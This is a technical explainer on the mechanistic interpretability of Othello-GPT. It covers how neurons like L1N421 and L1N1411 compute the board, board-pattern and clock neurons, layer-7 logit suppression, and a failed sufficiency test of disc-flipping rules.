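### When the neuron is wrong

In the 7 games where B4 or C4 was mine, L1N421 pushed them in the wrong direction and the network later recovered. Lin counted a square as settled when the probe gave one owner a probability above 0.8. By that standard, these squares settled as "mine" after layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four and layer 4 in two.

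Lin reports that the network takes longer to reach the right answer in these games. L1N421 may be part of the reason, but in two of the games the probe already read B4 or C4 as "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 had any effect, so other parts of the network were producing the same error. Lin studied projections and activations but did not ablate the neuron, so we don't know how much sooner the network would have got these squares right without it.

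### How much the rule explains

Lin estimated what share of the change in C4 the traced rule accounts for. L1N421 supplied about 37% of it. The traced part of the neuron's input, the embedding of A4 and the neurons in layer 0, comes to 0.998 + 1.121 out of 3.54, or about 60%. Multiplying the two gives

0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22

and Lin put the result at 20–25%. The multiplication assumes that a neuron's activation is proportional to its input, which is only roughly true of a neuron with a threshold.

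The missing 40% of the input is the direct contribution from layer 0's attention heads. Part of the missing 63% of the output comes from L1N1845 and L1N865, which together supply another 30% of what layer 1's neurons contribute. Both are active only occasionally and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs", so the network seems to have at least three neurons with overlapping versions of the same rule. Lin didn't work out how their conditions differ. If the 37% and the 30% are both shares of the neurons' contribution, the layer's other 2,045 neurons supply about a third.

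These figures describe C4 at one move of one game. The 50-game check tested when L1N421 is active but did not repeat the accounting, so the traced share could be much higher or lower in another position.

### A bag of heuristics

Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager proposed that the whole network works this way, computing the board with many independent rules. Each rule would cover a small part of the board and be right often but not always, and the network would still reach the correct answer because other rules outweigh each rule's mistakes. They call this a bag of heuristics, in contrast to a compact algorithm that applies one procedure everywhere. This is their best guess, and they say they cannot rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

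L1N421 was one of the four researchers' main pieces of evidence that the model combines many unreliable rules. Another was that the probe's readings of a square often rise and fall several times between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if the model were adding up such rules. This second piece of evidence is weaker for two reasons. The probe was trained on the residual stream after layer 6 and may misread earlier layers, as the researchers acknowledge. An exact method that worked in stages could also produce wrong intermediate values.

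*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a second example from early in the network, using directions from a learned dictionary instead of neurons. In this example, White's move encloses a black disc, and the three discs on the line come from three consecutive moves. Attention in layer 0 retrieves the three moves and adds who played each one. The MLP in layer 1 then acts as an AND gate and marks the middle disc as flipped. Unlike L1N421, this rule includes colours, but it takes them from who played each disc, and a disc may have changed colour since. It is also a local rule that works from recent moves rather than a finished board.

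It is hard to tell a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. In the online discussion of the hypothesis, one reader pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, with loops over squares and directions, also performs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, as they would in a transformer, they would look like unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

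By this test, Lin's two notes give different results. The move detectors have a very short description: for every playable square, one neuron is active when that square was the last move. L1N421 seems to have no such description, because Lin and her co-authors report that its rule does not carry over to other positions on the board. This would be expected from a bag of heuristics, although one neuron is a small sample. A later attempt to predict flips from a family of rules mostly failed, but it tested only one kind of rule.

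### Working from unfinished boards

Another reader asked whether a transformer of this size could do much better than heuristics. Suppose the network finishes the board for every move in layer 5. To get the board for move 20 by updating the previous one, it would need the finished board for move 19. Attention can't read that board until layer 6, when the board for move 20 should already be finished. Layers 0 to 5 can therefore copy information only from unfinished boards for earlier moves.

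This rules out a separate component that determines which discs each move flips, because such a component would need its own earlier results as input. The reader concluded that the incomplete boards are probably heuristic guesses, but acknowledged that the network might divide the work differently, for instance by computing one half of the board before the other.

L1N421 fits this argument. The list of moves, which is available from the start, is enough to determine whether B4 is occupied, but whether B4 is mine also depends on every flip so far. A neuron in layer 1 can have reliable information about which squares are occupied but not about whose discs are on them, which may be why L1N421's rule checks for discs and ignores their colours.

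*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. If each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, the network has to compute it in a deeper layer than the previous one, and eventually runs out of layers. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, so at one update per layer it could follow 8 moves, but a game can have 60.

Despite this argument, the network can sometimes reuse a finished board. Boards for early moves need fewer updates, so they can be ready in earlier layers. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) shows that in each layer, the probe reads the board very accurately up to some point in the game, after which accuracy starts to fall. Accuracy over whole games rises with depth, so that point presumably moves later from layer to layer. When processing later moves, the network can then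 use boards that are already correct for the opening.

The network still can't be adding just one move per layer. Lin and her co-authors found that it has mostly worked out the board state by around layer 5. To cover 59 moves in six layers, the stretch of moves it tracks accurately would have to grow by about ten moves per layer on average.

Maar also found a possible use for unfinished boards. Many attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from the boards of earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the board for the previous move had the wrong owner for D3. Attention in layer 1 corrected this at the current move, apparently because the board from three moves back recorded that D3 had just flipped.

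Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games by reducing the input to the attention heads to a few directions for each square, such as "mine", "theirs" and "flipped". The probe read the same colours from the heads' output as it did with the full input 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% of the time for some combinations of layer, move and square. With the "flipped" direction alone, agreement was still 76.8%. Maar regards the mechanism as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

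Evidence from training also suggests that later moves depend on work done at earlier ones. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) distinguished the training signal that comes from predicting the next move from the signal that comes from later predictions and reaches back through attention. For squares that did not affect the next move, later predictions had a positive influence on how the network represented them (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05), while the interval for the next prediction included zero. Weights shared between positions had a larger influence (2.93 to 9.91). When Rofin and colleagues blocked the signal from later predictions, the network performed worse and represented the board much less accurately. Blocking that signal would probably matter little if the network rebuilt the board from the list of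 moves every time.

Even so, a simple shortcut based on the list of moves can work well. In a one-layer network, attention can read only the moves themselves, not a board representation computed at an earlier position. The one-layer, one-head network that Hazineh and colleagues trained still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, apparently without using its representation of the board.

None of this shows that the network has to use heuristics. Some problems that look sequential can be solved exactly in a few layers, because several updates can be combined into one. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes such a method for shuffles of a set of objects. The first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Six layers are therefore enough for 64 shuffles. Mozer and colleagues accept that such solutions exist but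 point out that training may not find them.

Othello moves are harder to combine than shuffles. A shuffle moves objects in the same way whatever they are, so two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. The effect of playing A4 depends on the discs already on the board, so describing the combined effect of two moves takes a list of cases, which gets longer with every move. There may be a way to shorten the list, and the architectural argument doesn't rule this out.

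Complexity theory doesn't settle the question either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reviews results showing that, if an unproven conjecture holds, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the hardest problems of this kind, including chess in certain notations. But these results concern sequences of unlimited length, and an Othello game lasts at most 60 moves.

Experiments on chess suggest that the lack of recurrence makes transformers less accurate at tracking the board in practice. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), recurrent networks, which pass a state from each move to the next, reproduced the exact board more often than a transformer at small and medium sizes. The results do not support a single ranking across all sizes, and on games of random legal moves the strongest model got the whole board right only about 80% of the time.

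## Board-pattern neurons and the neurons that lower legal moves

Once the network has computed the board state, the rest of its task is simpler. Legal moves depend only on the current position, so this step doesn't need results from earlier moves. Lin and her co-authors found several hundred neurons that each respond to lines making one particular move legal. They also found neurons in the last layer that respond to such lines but lower the move's logit.

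### Legality as a table

An ordinary program checks a move by starting at the blank square and stepping outwards in each of the eight directions. A network can instead use a table with one entry for each way of flanking a line. One entry is "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine", which L5N1393 responds to, and another is "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 theirs, F3 mine". A move is legal if at least one of its entries matches the board.

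We can count the entries. A pattern that flanks k discs is k + 2 squares long and fits into a row of eight squares in 7 − k places. The eight rows therefore hold 8(7 − k) such lines, and so do the eight columns. Each of the two diagonal directions holds (7 − k)². The blank square can be at either end of the line, which doubles the total:

2 × [16(7 − k) + 2(7 − k)²] = 4(7 − k)(15 − k)

| Discs flanked (k) | All patterns | Patterns starting from a playable square |
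|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 304 |
| 2 | 260 | 228 |
| 3 | 192 | 180 |
| 4 | 132 | 132 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 1,036 | 960 |

Lin and her co-authors count 1,036 patterns in total. Of these, 76 start from one of the four central squares, which are never blank, so only 960 can make a move legal. Each corner has 18 patterns, and each of the other edge squares has 16. The squares one step in from the edge have 15 each, and those around the centre have 17.

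The network has more than enough neurons for this table. Each entry is an AND of three or more conditions, which one neuron can compute approximately. A layer has 2,048 neurons, so using one neuron per entry would take up less than half a layer.

The table also bears on whether the network uses a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. The rule followed by L1N421 is sometimes wrong, but the table is exact if the board is right, and one sentence can generate all of it. The network would still need separate weights for each entry, because an MLP does not reuse its weights from square to square as an image network does. A reader of the bag-of-heuristics proposal pointed out that applying one general rule at every position may be no more efficient than storing the conditions for each square. We should therefore expect hundreds of neurons tied to particular squares even if the network learned the rule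 in its simplest form.

### Which neurons match the table

Lin and her co-authors treated each neuron as a classifier that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared its output with the patterns present on 60,000 boards. Neurons in the second half of the network matched groups of patterns, so the researchers scored each neuron on how reliably it was on when any pattern in its group was present and off when none was.

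Researchers found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 whose patterns all make the same move legal, and called them board-pattern neurons. These neurons make up 3.7% of the network's neurons, or about ten for each playable square.

Neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 with an F1 above 0.99 cover 75.2% of all patterns. With looser criteria, including a threshold of 0.9, coverage rises to 90.6%. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentages of 1,036 or 960 patterns. They give 15 to 18 patterns per square, which fits only the playable squares, but their total of 1,036 includes the four centre squares. The percentages don't show which total was used, because a whole number of patterns out of either total can round to each percentage.

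| Coverage reported | If the total is 1,036 | If the total is 960 |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2% | 779 covered, 181 usable patterns missing | 722 covered, 238 missing |
| 90.6% | 939 covered, 21 usable patterns missing | 870 covered, 90 missing |

No neuron can match a pattern that never occurs, so neurons could cover at most 92.7% of the 1,036 patterns. Under the looser criteria, neurons match almost all the patterns that do occur, but nearly a tenth of the full 1,036 still have no matching neuron.

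It also matters which patterns are missing. Lines of one to three flanked discs make up about three quarters of the table on either count, so a network could reach roughly 75% by covering all the short lines and none of the long ones. Missing the long lines would probably do little damage, since a line of six flanked discs needs eight squares in exactly the right state and should be rare. Missing the same number of short lines would give the same percentage but do much more damage.

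### How one neuron can cover several patterns

A neuron can compute "this pattern or that one" for two patterns along the same line, even though it takes only one weighted sum and applies one threshold. For example, the two diagonal entries above both require C0 to be blank and D1 to be theirs. One also requires E2 to be mine, while the other requires E2 to be theirs and F3 to be mine.

In an example with invented weights, "mine" on E2 or F3 adds 1 to the neuron's input and "theirs" subtracts 1. A blank E2 subtracts 3, and a blank F3 subtracts 1. The total from E2 and F3 is then at least 0 when the two squares fit one of the patterns, and −2 or less otherwise. A threshold at −1 separates the two cases, and large enough weights on C0 and D1 enforce the conditions that the patterns share.

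Patterns along different lines are harder for one neuron to detect. Suppose the neuron should also respond when C0 is blank, C1 is theirs and C2 is mine. The table shows four positions with C0 blank and no other discs on either line.

| Position | D1 | E2 | C1 | C2 | C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theirs | mine | mine | theirs | legal by the diagonal |
| 2 | mine | theirs | theirs | mine | legal by the row |
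| 3 | theirs | theirs | mine | mine | not legal by either |
| 4 | mine | mine | theirs | theirs | not legal by either |

Positions 1 and 2 are opposites on all four squares. If we add the neuron's inputs in these two positions, the weights for "mine" and "theirs" cancel, whatever they are. The same happens with positions 3 and 4, so both pairs give the same total. Leaving aside the small effect of LayerNorm, this means no threshold can have both legal positions above it and both illegal ones below it.

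A neuron that scores above 0.99 on patterns in several directions must therefore do something other than read those squares and apply a threshold. Positions like these four may be too rare to affect its score. Or the neuron may read C0's logit, which earlier layers have already raised, and so repeat a result that other neurons computed. The F1 score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

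### When a perfect score means nothing

Restricting the patterns to those for a single move solved a problem with neurons that had a non-zero activation at every move of every game. These neurons were perfect classifiers for the union of all board patterns, because at least one pattern is present whenever the player has a legal move. But we learn nothing about the position from knowing that such a neuron is active.

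To see how much of a score comes from this effect, let p be the share of positions in which the union is present. A neuron that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If p is 0.98, a neuron that is always on scores an F1 of 0.99 without distinguishing anything. For a single move, p is much lower. If eight of the 60 playable squares are legal in a typical position, p averages about 0.13, and a neuron that is always on scores about 0.24. An F1 of 0.99 for a single move is therefore evidence that the neuron distinguishes positions where the move is legal from positions where it is not.

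*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to probes. It puts a probe's accuracy on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple baseline and 1 is the highest possible score. For Othello-GPT, the baseline uses where players placed their discs but ignores every flip. When squares are labelled mine, theirs or empty, the baseline gets about 80.3% right and the probe on the network's activations gets 98.6%, which gives a corrected score of 0.93. When squares are labelled black, white or empty, the probe gets 74.5% right and the baseline gets 76.2%, so the corrected score is slightly negative.

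Even for single moves, a neuron can have a high F1 on a union of patterns and still miss the rare ones. Suppose one pattern in a group occurs on 2,000 boards and another occurs on ten other boards. A neuron that is on for all 2,000, misses all ten and is never on by mistake has an F1 of 0.998. The coverage figure would count both patterns, although the neuron is never on for the second. Lin and her co-authors write that a good classifier of a union has high recall on each pattern in it. Their coverage figures avoid this problem if they enforced that requirement for every pattern separately.

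### What happens without a board-pattern neuron

To find out what these neurons do, Lin and her co-authors ablated each one in games containing any of its patterns and measured how the probabilities of the corresponding move and all other moves changed. They found few board-pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2. In layers 3 to 6, ablation on average lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points and raised that of each other move by 0.03 percentage points.

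The 0.03-point average adds little evidence. Probabilities sum to 1, so when one move loses 1.5 points, the other 60 must gain 1.5 points in total, or 0.025 on average. The average would be the same if one illegal move had gained all 1.5 points. A better test of whether a neuron acts only on its own move would report the changes for legal and illegal squares separately.

The effect on the target is small. If there are eight legal moves, a fall from 12.5% to 11% corresponds to lowering the logit by about 0.14. It would take more than 60 contributions of this size to close the gap of about nine between legal and illegal moves, but each square has only about ten board-pattern neurons.

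Removing a single neuron has a small effect, perhaps partly because the remaining neurons compensate. Removing a whole group can have a much larger effect. In one position that Singh and colleagues show, ablating the neurons for one pattern lowered a legal move's logit from 8.56 to 4.05. The single-neuron results still show that, on average, neurons in these layers promote the moves that their patterns make legal. Lin and her co-authors state this conclusion only for layers 3 to 5, although their average also includes layer 6.

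The logits also build up gradually. When Lin and her co-authors applied the unembedding after each layer, the logits for legal moves rose through the network and those for illegal moves fell. Illegal squares next to a disc tended to have higher logits than other illegal squares. The researchers suspect that the network has also learned a cruder rule, that a move needs a neighbouring disc. Every legal move satisfies this rule, but so do many illegal ones.

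Promoting a move can also disturb the board representation. *othello gpt 0* (2025) gives the example of a neuron in the 6×6 network that promotes F2 in response to a line along its row. The output direction for F2 overlaps with the directions for "E3 theirs" and "D4 mine". E3 and D4 lie on a diagonal from F2, and F2 would also be legal if they had those owners. A neuron that responds to one line therefore writes some evidence for another, whether or not that other line is on the board. *othello gpt 0* suggests that this overlap is why its probes read the board less accurately towards the end of the network.

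### Neurons that lower legal moves

In layer 7, ablating a board-pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average. This is consistent with the neurons' output weights, which give almost all of them a strongly negative attribution to the move's logit (below −0.8). These neurons pass the same F1 test as the neurons in layers 3 to 6, so a description of when a neuron is active can be correct without indicating whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the move.

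Some neurons suppress legal moves, even though the network was trained to predict them. Lin and her co-authors suggest that this is because the training objective favours equal probabilities for all legal moves. Giving one legal move too much probability leaves too little for the others, which training penalises.

Suppose eight moves are legal and each has a logit of 8.56, the value in Singh and colleagues' example. Seven of the moves have one pattern on the board, but C0 has two, a diagonal and a row. The neuron for the second pattern adds 1.26 to C0's logit, the same amount as the invented neuron in the first worked example. For simplicity, the table ignores illegal moves.

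| | C0's logit | Other legal logits | Probability of C0 | Probability of each other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for every move | 8.56 | 8.56 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Second pattern for C0 | 9.82 | 8.56 | 33.5% | 9.5% |
| Layer 7 subtracts 1.26 | 8.56 | 8.56 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

C0 is no more likely to be the next move when two lines make it legal, but the probability the network gives it nearly triples. This raises the expected training loss from ln 8, about 2.08, to 2.20. Putting 0.1% of the probability on illegal moves raises the loss by only 0.001, so an overshoot of this kind adds about a hundred times as much loss as the illegal moves that most measures of the network's accuracy count.

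A neuron in layer 7 could correct the overshoot without counting patterns. It would read C0's logit from the residual stream, become active when the logit exceeds some level c, and subtract the excess. With a simple threshold in place of GELU, the result is

z − max(0, z − c) = min(z, c)

where z is C0's logit before the correction. Earlier layers can then raise legal moves by uneven amounts, as long as each one ends up above c, and the last layer brings them all down to the same level. Such a neuron would be active whenever C0 is clearly legal, for whatever reason. It would then look like an excellent classifier for the union of all C0's patterns without reading a single disc.

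This would also help explain why the measured effect is so large. With eight legal moves, an increase of 15 points corresponds to removing a contribution of about −0.98 from the logit. Because the increase is an average over positions with the neuron's patterns, the correction probably isn't limited to the occasional move with two patterns. It may be that earlier layers routinely raise the logits of legal moves too far and the last layer lowers them.

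Nanda guessed that layer 7 had adapted to dropout, which is another possible explanation. Training with dropout favors networks that promote each move several times over and then correct the total. Both explanations could be true, since the extra copies would create the overshoot that the last layer removes. To separate them, researchers could train a network without dropout and look for the same neurons, or compare moves that have one pattern with moves that have two or three. If the neurons level out the logits, their activation should rise with the logit that reaches them, even when the set of patterns stays the same. Lin and her co-authors offer levelling as a hypothesis and report neither test.

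Other work suggests that the last layer differs from the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues leave layer 7 out of their replacement experiments because it appears to clean up the final output and simple rules do not explain it well. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) replaced each MLP of a six-layer network for the 6×6 board with a wider layer trained to keep few units active. The average position needed about 10 to 30 active units in each of the first five layers and 228 in the last. Levelling the logits could contribute to this difference, because it requires adjusting every legal move at once. It is hard to say how much, since the last layer may also do several other things and no later layer can finish its work.

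### Cutting the last layer's direct input

If layer 7 only trimmed logits that earlier layers had raised, it should need those logits as input. Maar tested something close to this by changing the input to the last MLP, which is normally the residual stream after layer 6 plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. Maar kept the attention output but replaced the rest with the stream after layer 0. What layers 1 to 6 had added at the current position could then reach the last MLP only through layer 7's attention.

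The damaged network still predicted legal moves well. On 1,024 games, its most probable move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. The intact figure is close to the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported with the same measure. At about 59 predictions per game, the damaged network made roughly 37 illegal choices and the intact network roughly 4. The ratio of about nine is uncertain because these counts are small, but the damaged network clearly makes more mistakes.

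The damage is greater on a stricter measure, Maar's F1 for legal moves, which fell from 0.993 to 0.961. Its shortfall from a perfect score grew more than fivefold. After the change, the network can nearly always find one legal move, but it is less reliable at finding all of them.

Maar's result does not show that layers 1 to 6 are unnecessary, because layer 7's attention heads still read the stream after layer 6, with everything those layers computed. The heads might copy information about legal moves from the current position, or from earlier positions where many of the same moves were legal. When Maar removed some middle layers at early moves and some early layers at late moves, performance dropped.

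The result weakens the simplest account of board-pattern neurons, in which each one adds directly to a logit through the unembedding. Maar says he replaced the stream itself, which would have removed both the direct contributions of layers 1 to 6 to the logits and the last MLP's usual input. The network still nearly always produced a legal move. Yet those direct contributions are almost enough on their own. Nanda and colleagues found that unembedding the stream before the last layer gave an illegal top choice only 0.4% of the time. The network therefore seems to have at least two routes from the board to a legal move, and direct attribution measures only one of them. The last MLP must also be able to do more than trim logits.

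### Clock neurons

Some neurons depend more on how many moves the players have made than on which moves they were. Lin and her co-authors call them clock neurons. One example is L0N18, a first-layer neuron whose activation changes with the phase of the game. They found evidence that these neurons respond to the position embedding, a vector that the network adds to each move's own vector to mark its place in the sequence of moves.

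The move number helps predict which moves are legal. No corner can be legal in the first few moves, because the discs have not spread far enough from the centre. Corners and edges are legal much more often later, though perhaps not in the last few moves, when most of them are full. Lin and her co-authors suggest that clock neurons raise or lower the model's scores for moves accordingly.

Such a rule would be useless to a network with a perfect board and a complete table, since the table already determines which moves are legal. It helps only if the other evidence is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has evidence for a corner move that is ten times as likely to appear when the move is legal as when it isn't. If corners are legal once for every 100 times they are illegal at this stage, the move has only about a 9% chance of being legal. If the ratio is one to five,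 the chance rises to about 67%. Clock neurons therefore fit the idea of a network that combines imperfect rules, but it is still unclear how the later layers use them.

Move number could also help the network identify whose turn it is. In the 6×6 network, *othello gpt 0* finds that the position embedding seems to record whether a move is odd or even, and that neighbouring positions have more similar embeddings than distant ones. That network's training games contained no passes, so knowing whether a move was odd or even was enough to identify the player. In the games that Cao and colleagues use for the 8×8 network, a player who cannot move is skipped, and the other player moves twice in a row, but the move list does not mark the skip. After a skip, a network that relied only on odd and even would swap "mine" and "theirs" for the whole board.

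It can be hard to tell a clock neuron from one that responds to the board. One unit in the second layer of Zhang's replacement network is active when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves. Its activation rises from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32, the end of the game. Every move adds one disc, so in a game without passes the number of discs is the move number plus four. Another unit fits the description "all four corners occupied and three edges full" almost perfectly, but in the game shown it is active only at the last move, as a unit that responded to the end of the game would be.

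The same problem can affect board-pattern neurons, because long lines and corner moves are more common late in the game. A neuron that tracks move number will therefore correlate with those patterns even if it doesn't respond to the discs. Cao and colleagues found that move number was the strongest nuisance variable in their experiments, so for one experiment they took 40 examples at each move from 10 to 34. A similar precaution for neurons would be to compare positions with and without the pattern at the same move number. A neuron that only tracks move number would be about equally active in both groups, while the activity of one that responds to the pattern would still differ between them.

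## Disc-flipping neurons and a failed test of sufficiency

A board pattern makes a move legal, and playing the move flips the opponent's discs in that pattern. If some neurons detect patterns before a move, others might detect the flips afterwards. Maar looked for such neurons in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which is based on his bachelor's thesis. The search was encouraging, but the neurons failed a test of whether they were enough to produce the flips.

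### L1N1411 and one diagonal

The example comes from layer 1 at position 19 of a game, counting from 0. White has just moved, so black's discs are "mine" and white's are "theirs". The layer's attention heads mark D3 as mine, and the MLP then correctly marks it as flipped and theirs. Direct attribution traces the MLP's update to one neuron, L1N1411.

Judging by its weights, L1N1411 is active when the opponent has just placed a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and flipped every disc on the diagonal between it and C2, where they already had a disc. A move on F5 flips D3 and E4, a move on G6 also flips F5, and a move on H7 also flips F5 and G6. Neither player can move on E4, because it is one of the four squares that start with a disc, so the neuron seems to cover every possible capture along this diagonal that ends at C2.

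Maar had seen similar patterns in the weights of several other neurons. He also looked at two randomly chosen cases in which a disc changed from "not flipped" to "flipped". In both, direct attribution pointed to a single neuron with the weights he expected. For L1N1411, he also replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. The network still flipped the disc, so that neuron and the attention heads were enough in that position.

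### A rule for every flip

Maar then defined a family of rules, each with an end square that belongs to the opponent, one of eight directions, and the number of my discs, from 1 to 6, that the move flips before reaching the end square. L1N1411 should match the three rules with C2 as the end square, a direction up and to the left, and two, three or four flipped discs.

Of the 64 × 8 × 6 = 3,072 combinations, 1,036 fit on the board, and 960 of those can occur in a game. The ones that fit are the board patterns from the previous section, identified by their far end. Only one line connects a flipped disc to the square just played, so each flipped disc falls under exactly one rule, and the family of rules accounts for flipping completely and exactly.

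To match neurons to rules, Maar used 10,000 games. For each pair, he took the neuron's average activation when the rule applied and subtracted its average when the rule didn't apply. If the difference was above 0.17, he assigned the neuron to the rule. He chose 0.17 because GELU never goes below about −0.17, so

average when the rule applies > average otherwise + 0.17 ≥ 0

An assigned neuron therefore has a positive average activation when its rule applies. The threshold does not guarantee that the activation is negative when the rule does not apply, although Maar took the difference to suggest that it is. The table shows four invented neurons.

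| Neuron | Average, rule applies | Average otherwise | Difference | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active only when the rule applies | 1.20 | −0.05 | 1.25 | yes |
| Active nearly all the time | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.30 | yes |
| Strongly active in a tenth of the rule's cases | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | yes |
| Weakly active whenever the rule applies | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.13 | no |

Most rules ended up with no neurons or only a handful. Some had a great many, especially in later layers.

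### Keeping only the matching neurons

For each move, Maar's program worked out which rules applied. It then set every neuron to its average activation, except those assigned to these rules. If the rules describe how the network flips discs, the remaining neurons should still flip the right discs.

Maar read the flips from the residual stream with a "flipped" probe, of the kind Nanda and colleagues had trained to detect which discs the latest move had captured. Their probe's F1 rises from 0.75 after the first layer to 0.97 after the sixth. They also showed that the network uses the probe's direction. When they subtracted it for one captured disc, the average number of errors in the network's moves, measured against the altered board, fell from 1.686 to 0.486, or by about 71%. Changing a disc's owner directly had removed about 96% of the errors.

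The test covered only the squares where the intact network's "flipped" reading had changed since the previous layer, in either direction. The score was the share of these squares on which the altered network's reading matched the intact network's. As a baseline, Maar averaged out all the neurons. In a stricter version of the test, he set each remaining neuron to its average activation in cases where its rule applies, which keeps only the information that the rule applies.

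Keeping the neurons assigned to rules and averaging out the rest gave no better results than averaging out every neuron, except in later layers. Many neurons in those layers had been assigned to rules, so the better results may be due to the number of neurons kept rather than to the rules. A useful control would be to keep the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

A rule with no assigned neurons was bound to fail the test. If none of the rules that apply to a move have neurons, the program averages out everything, just as the baseline does.

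### Why the test may have failed

The network may divide the work differently from Maar's rules. L1N421, for example, depends on which squares have discs but not on their colours. Maar's rules also describe only how discs become flipped, while his score includes changes from "flipped" back to "not flipped". The network presumably makes these changes when an earlier layer has wrongly marked a disc as flipped. Neurons that correct such mistakes need not match any rule that applies, so the test would often remove them.

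Another possibility is that the assignment of neurons was too loose, but this would explain the failure only if the extra neurons pushed in the wrong direction and the test had removed the neurons that normally cancel them out. Otherwise, each extra neuron left in place should bring the network closer to its normal state. Matching on activity alone can group neurons that do different things. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activity matched the condition that the last move had flipped G2. Of the top four, two wrote that G2 was "theirs", and the other two did something else involving G2. Maar's threshold also considers only when a neuron is active, so it would not separate the two kinds.

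The threshold may also have been too strict, excluding many weak neurons that matter together. In the case traced in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the strongest neuron supplied only about 37% of the change. Maar's score detects partial contributions poorly because it depends only on which side of a boundary the probe's reading falls on. In the invented example below, a positive total means "flipped", and averaged neurons contribute nothing.

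| | After attention | Assigned neurons | Other neurons | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 | flipped |
| Assigned neurons kept | −1.0 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | not flipped |
| All neurons averaged | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | not flipped |

The assigned neurons supply more than half of the change, but they score no higher than the baseline on the test. Measuring how far the total moved would show their contribution.

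Averaging out nearly a whole layer may also leave the residual stream in a state that the network never produces by itself. The baseline has the same problem, so this doesn't directly explain why the assigned neurons made no difference, but the disturbance could hide a small benefit from them. Singh and colleagues had more success replacing neurons with decision trees, but they replaced only neurons that the trees described well and left the others running.

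Finally, Maar acknowledges that his code may have a bug, because he thoroughly tested only the L1N1411 example. The code gave the right result there, so a bug would have to affect other cases.

Maar concluded that he should have picked some rules at random and checked their neurons in individual positions before running such a large experiment. He suggests repeating it for a single square or rule and looking at the failures. This could distinguish between most of the explanations. If restoring a few unassigned neurons brought back the flip, the problem would be the assignment. If it took hundreds, the flip would depend on many neurons acting together.

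### What the failure means for the bag of heuristics

Maar regards the result as possible mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and notes that he tested only a very specific set of rules. "Mild" seems right, because his rules are exact and together cover every flip in the game, so they are not heuristics. Success would have shown that the network stores something like a complete table of flips, which is closer to an exact method than to a collection of unreliable rules. The failure therefore counts against such a table at least as much as against the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis.

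A network that uses a bag of heuristics might well fail this test, because keeping only the neurons whose exact rule applies would remove much of the evidence that the network normally adds up. But this also makes the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis hard to test, because after almost any set of rules fails, the network could still be using a different set.

The result is stronger evidence against a more ambitious claim, that the few neurons with a clear matching rule can replace the rest of their layer. L1N1411 could do this in one position, but apparently such neurons can't in general.

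### Heads that follow one player's moves

Even a perfect list of flipping neurons would leave out part of the computation. An MLP neuron processes one position at a time and cannot access the board stored at an earlier move. L1N1411 could therefore detect the capture of D3 only if attention had already supplied information about who owned D3 before the move.

Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to every other move, and so follow one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own eight-layer network by type. Adding their figures for the two players gives the share of heads in each layer that follow a single player's moves.

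| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads | 62.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% | 26.7% |

The share drops sharply after layer 5, by which point the network has mostly computed the board state. Among the heads that follow one player, those in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the most recent moves.

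In the first layer of the original network, five of the eight heads follow one player. The other three, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, are the heads that Lin found carrying the information that B4 has a disc. This makes sense because a square is occupied regardless of who played there, so heads that carry this information don't need to separate the players.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests how an attention head can select one player's moves. It examines one such head in a smaller, six-layer Othello network and traces a high attention score mainly to the position embeddings and to features marking which player made each move.

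### How a colour travels forward

Maar proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, leaving the MLP to add the new disc and flip the captured ones. "Mine" refers to a different player after every move, so the labels must swap when the colour is copied from an odd number of moves back. They stay the same when it is copied from an even number back, because the same player is about to move.

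| Recorded at the earlier move | Meaning now, even number of moves back | Meaning now, odd number of moves back |
|---|---|---|
| mine | mine | theirs |
| theirs | theirs | mine |
| just flipped | theirs | mine |

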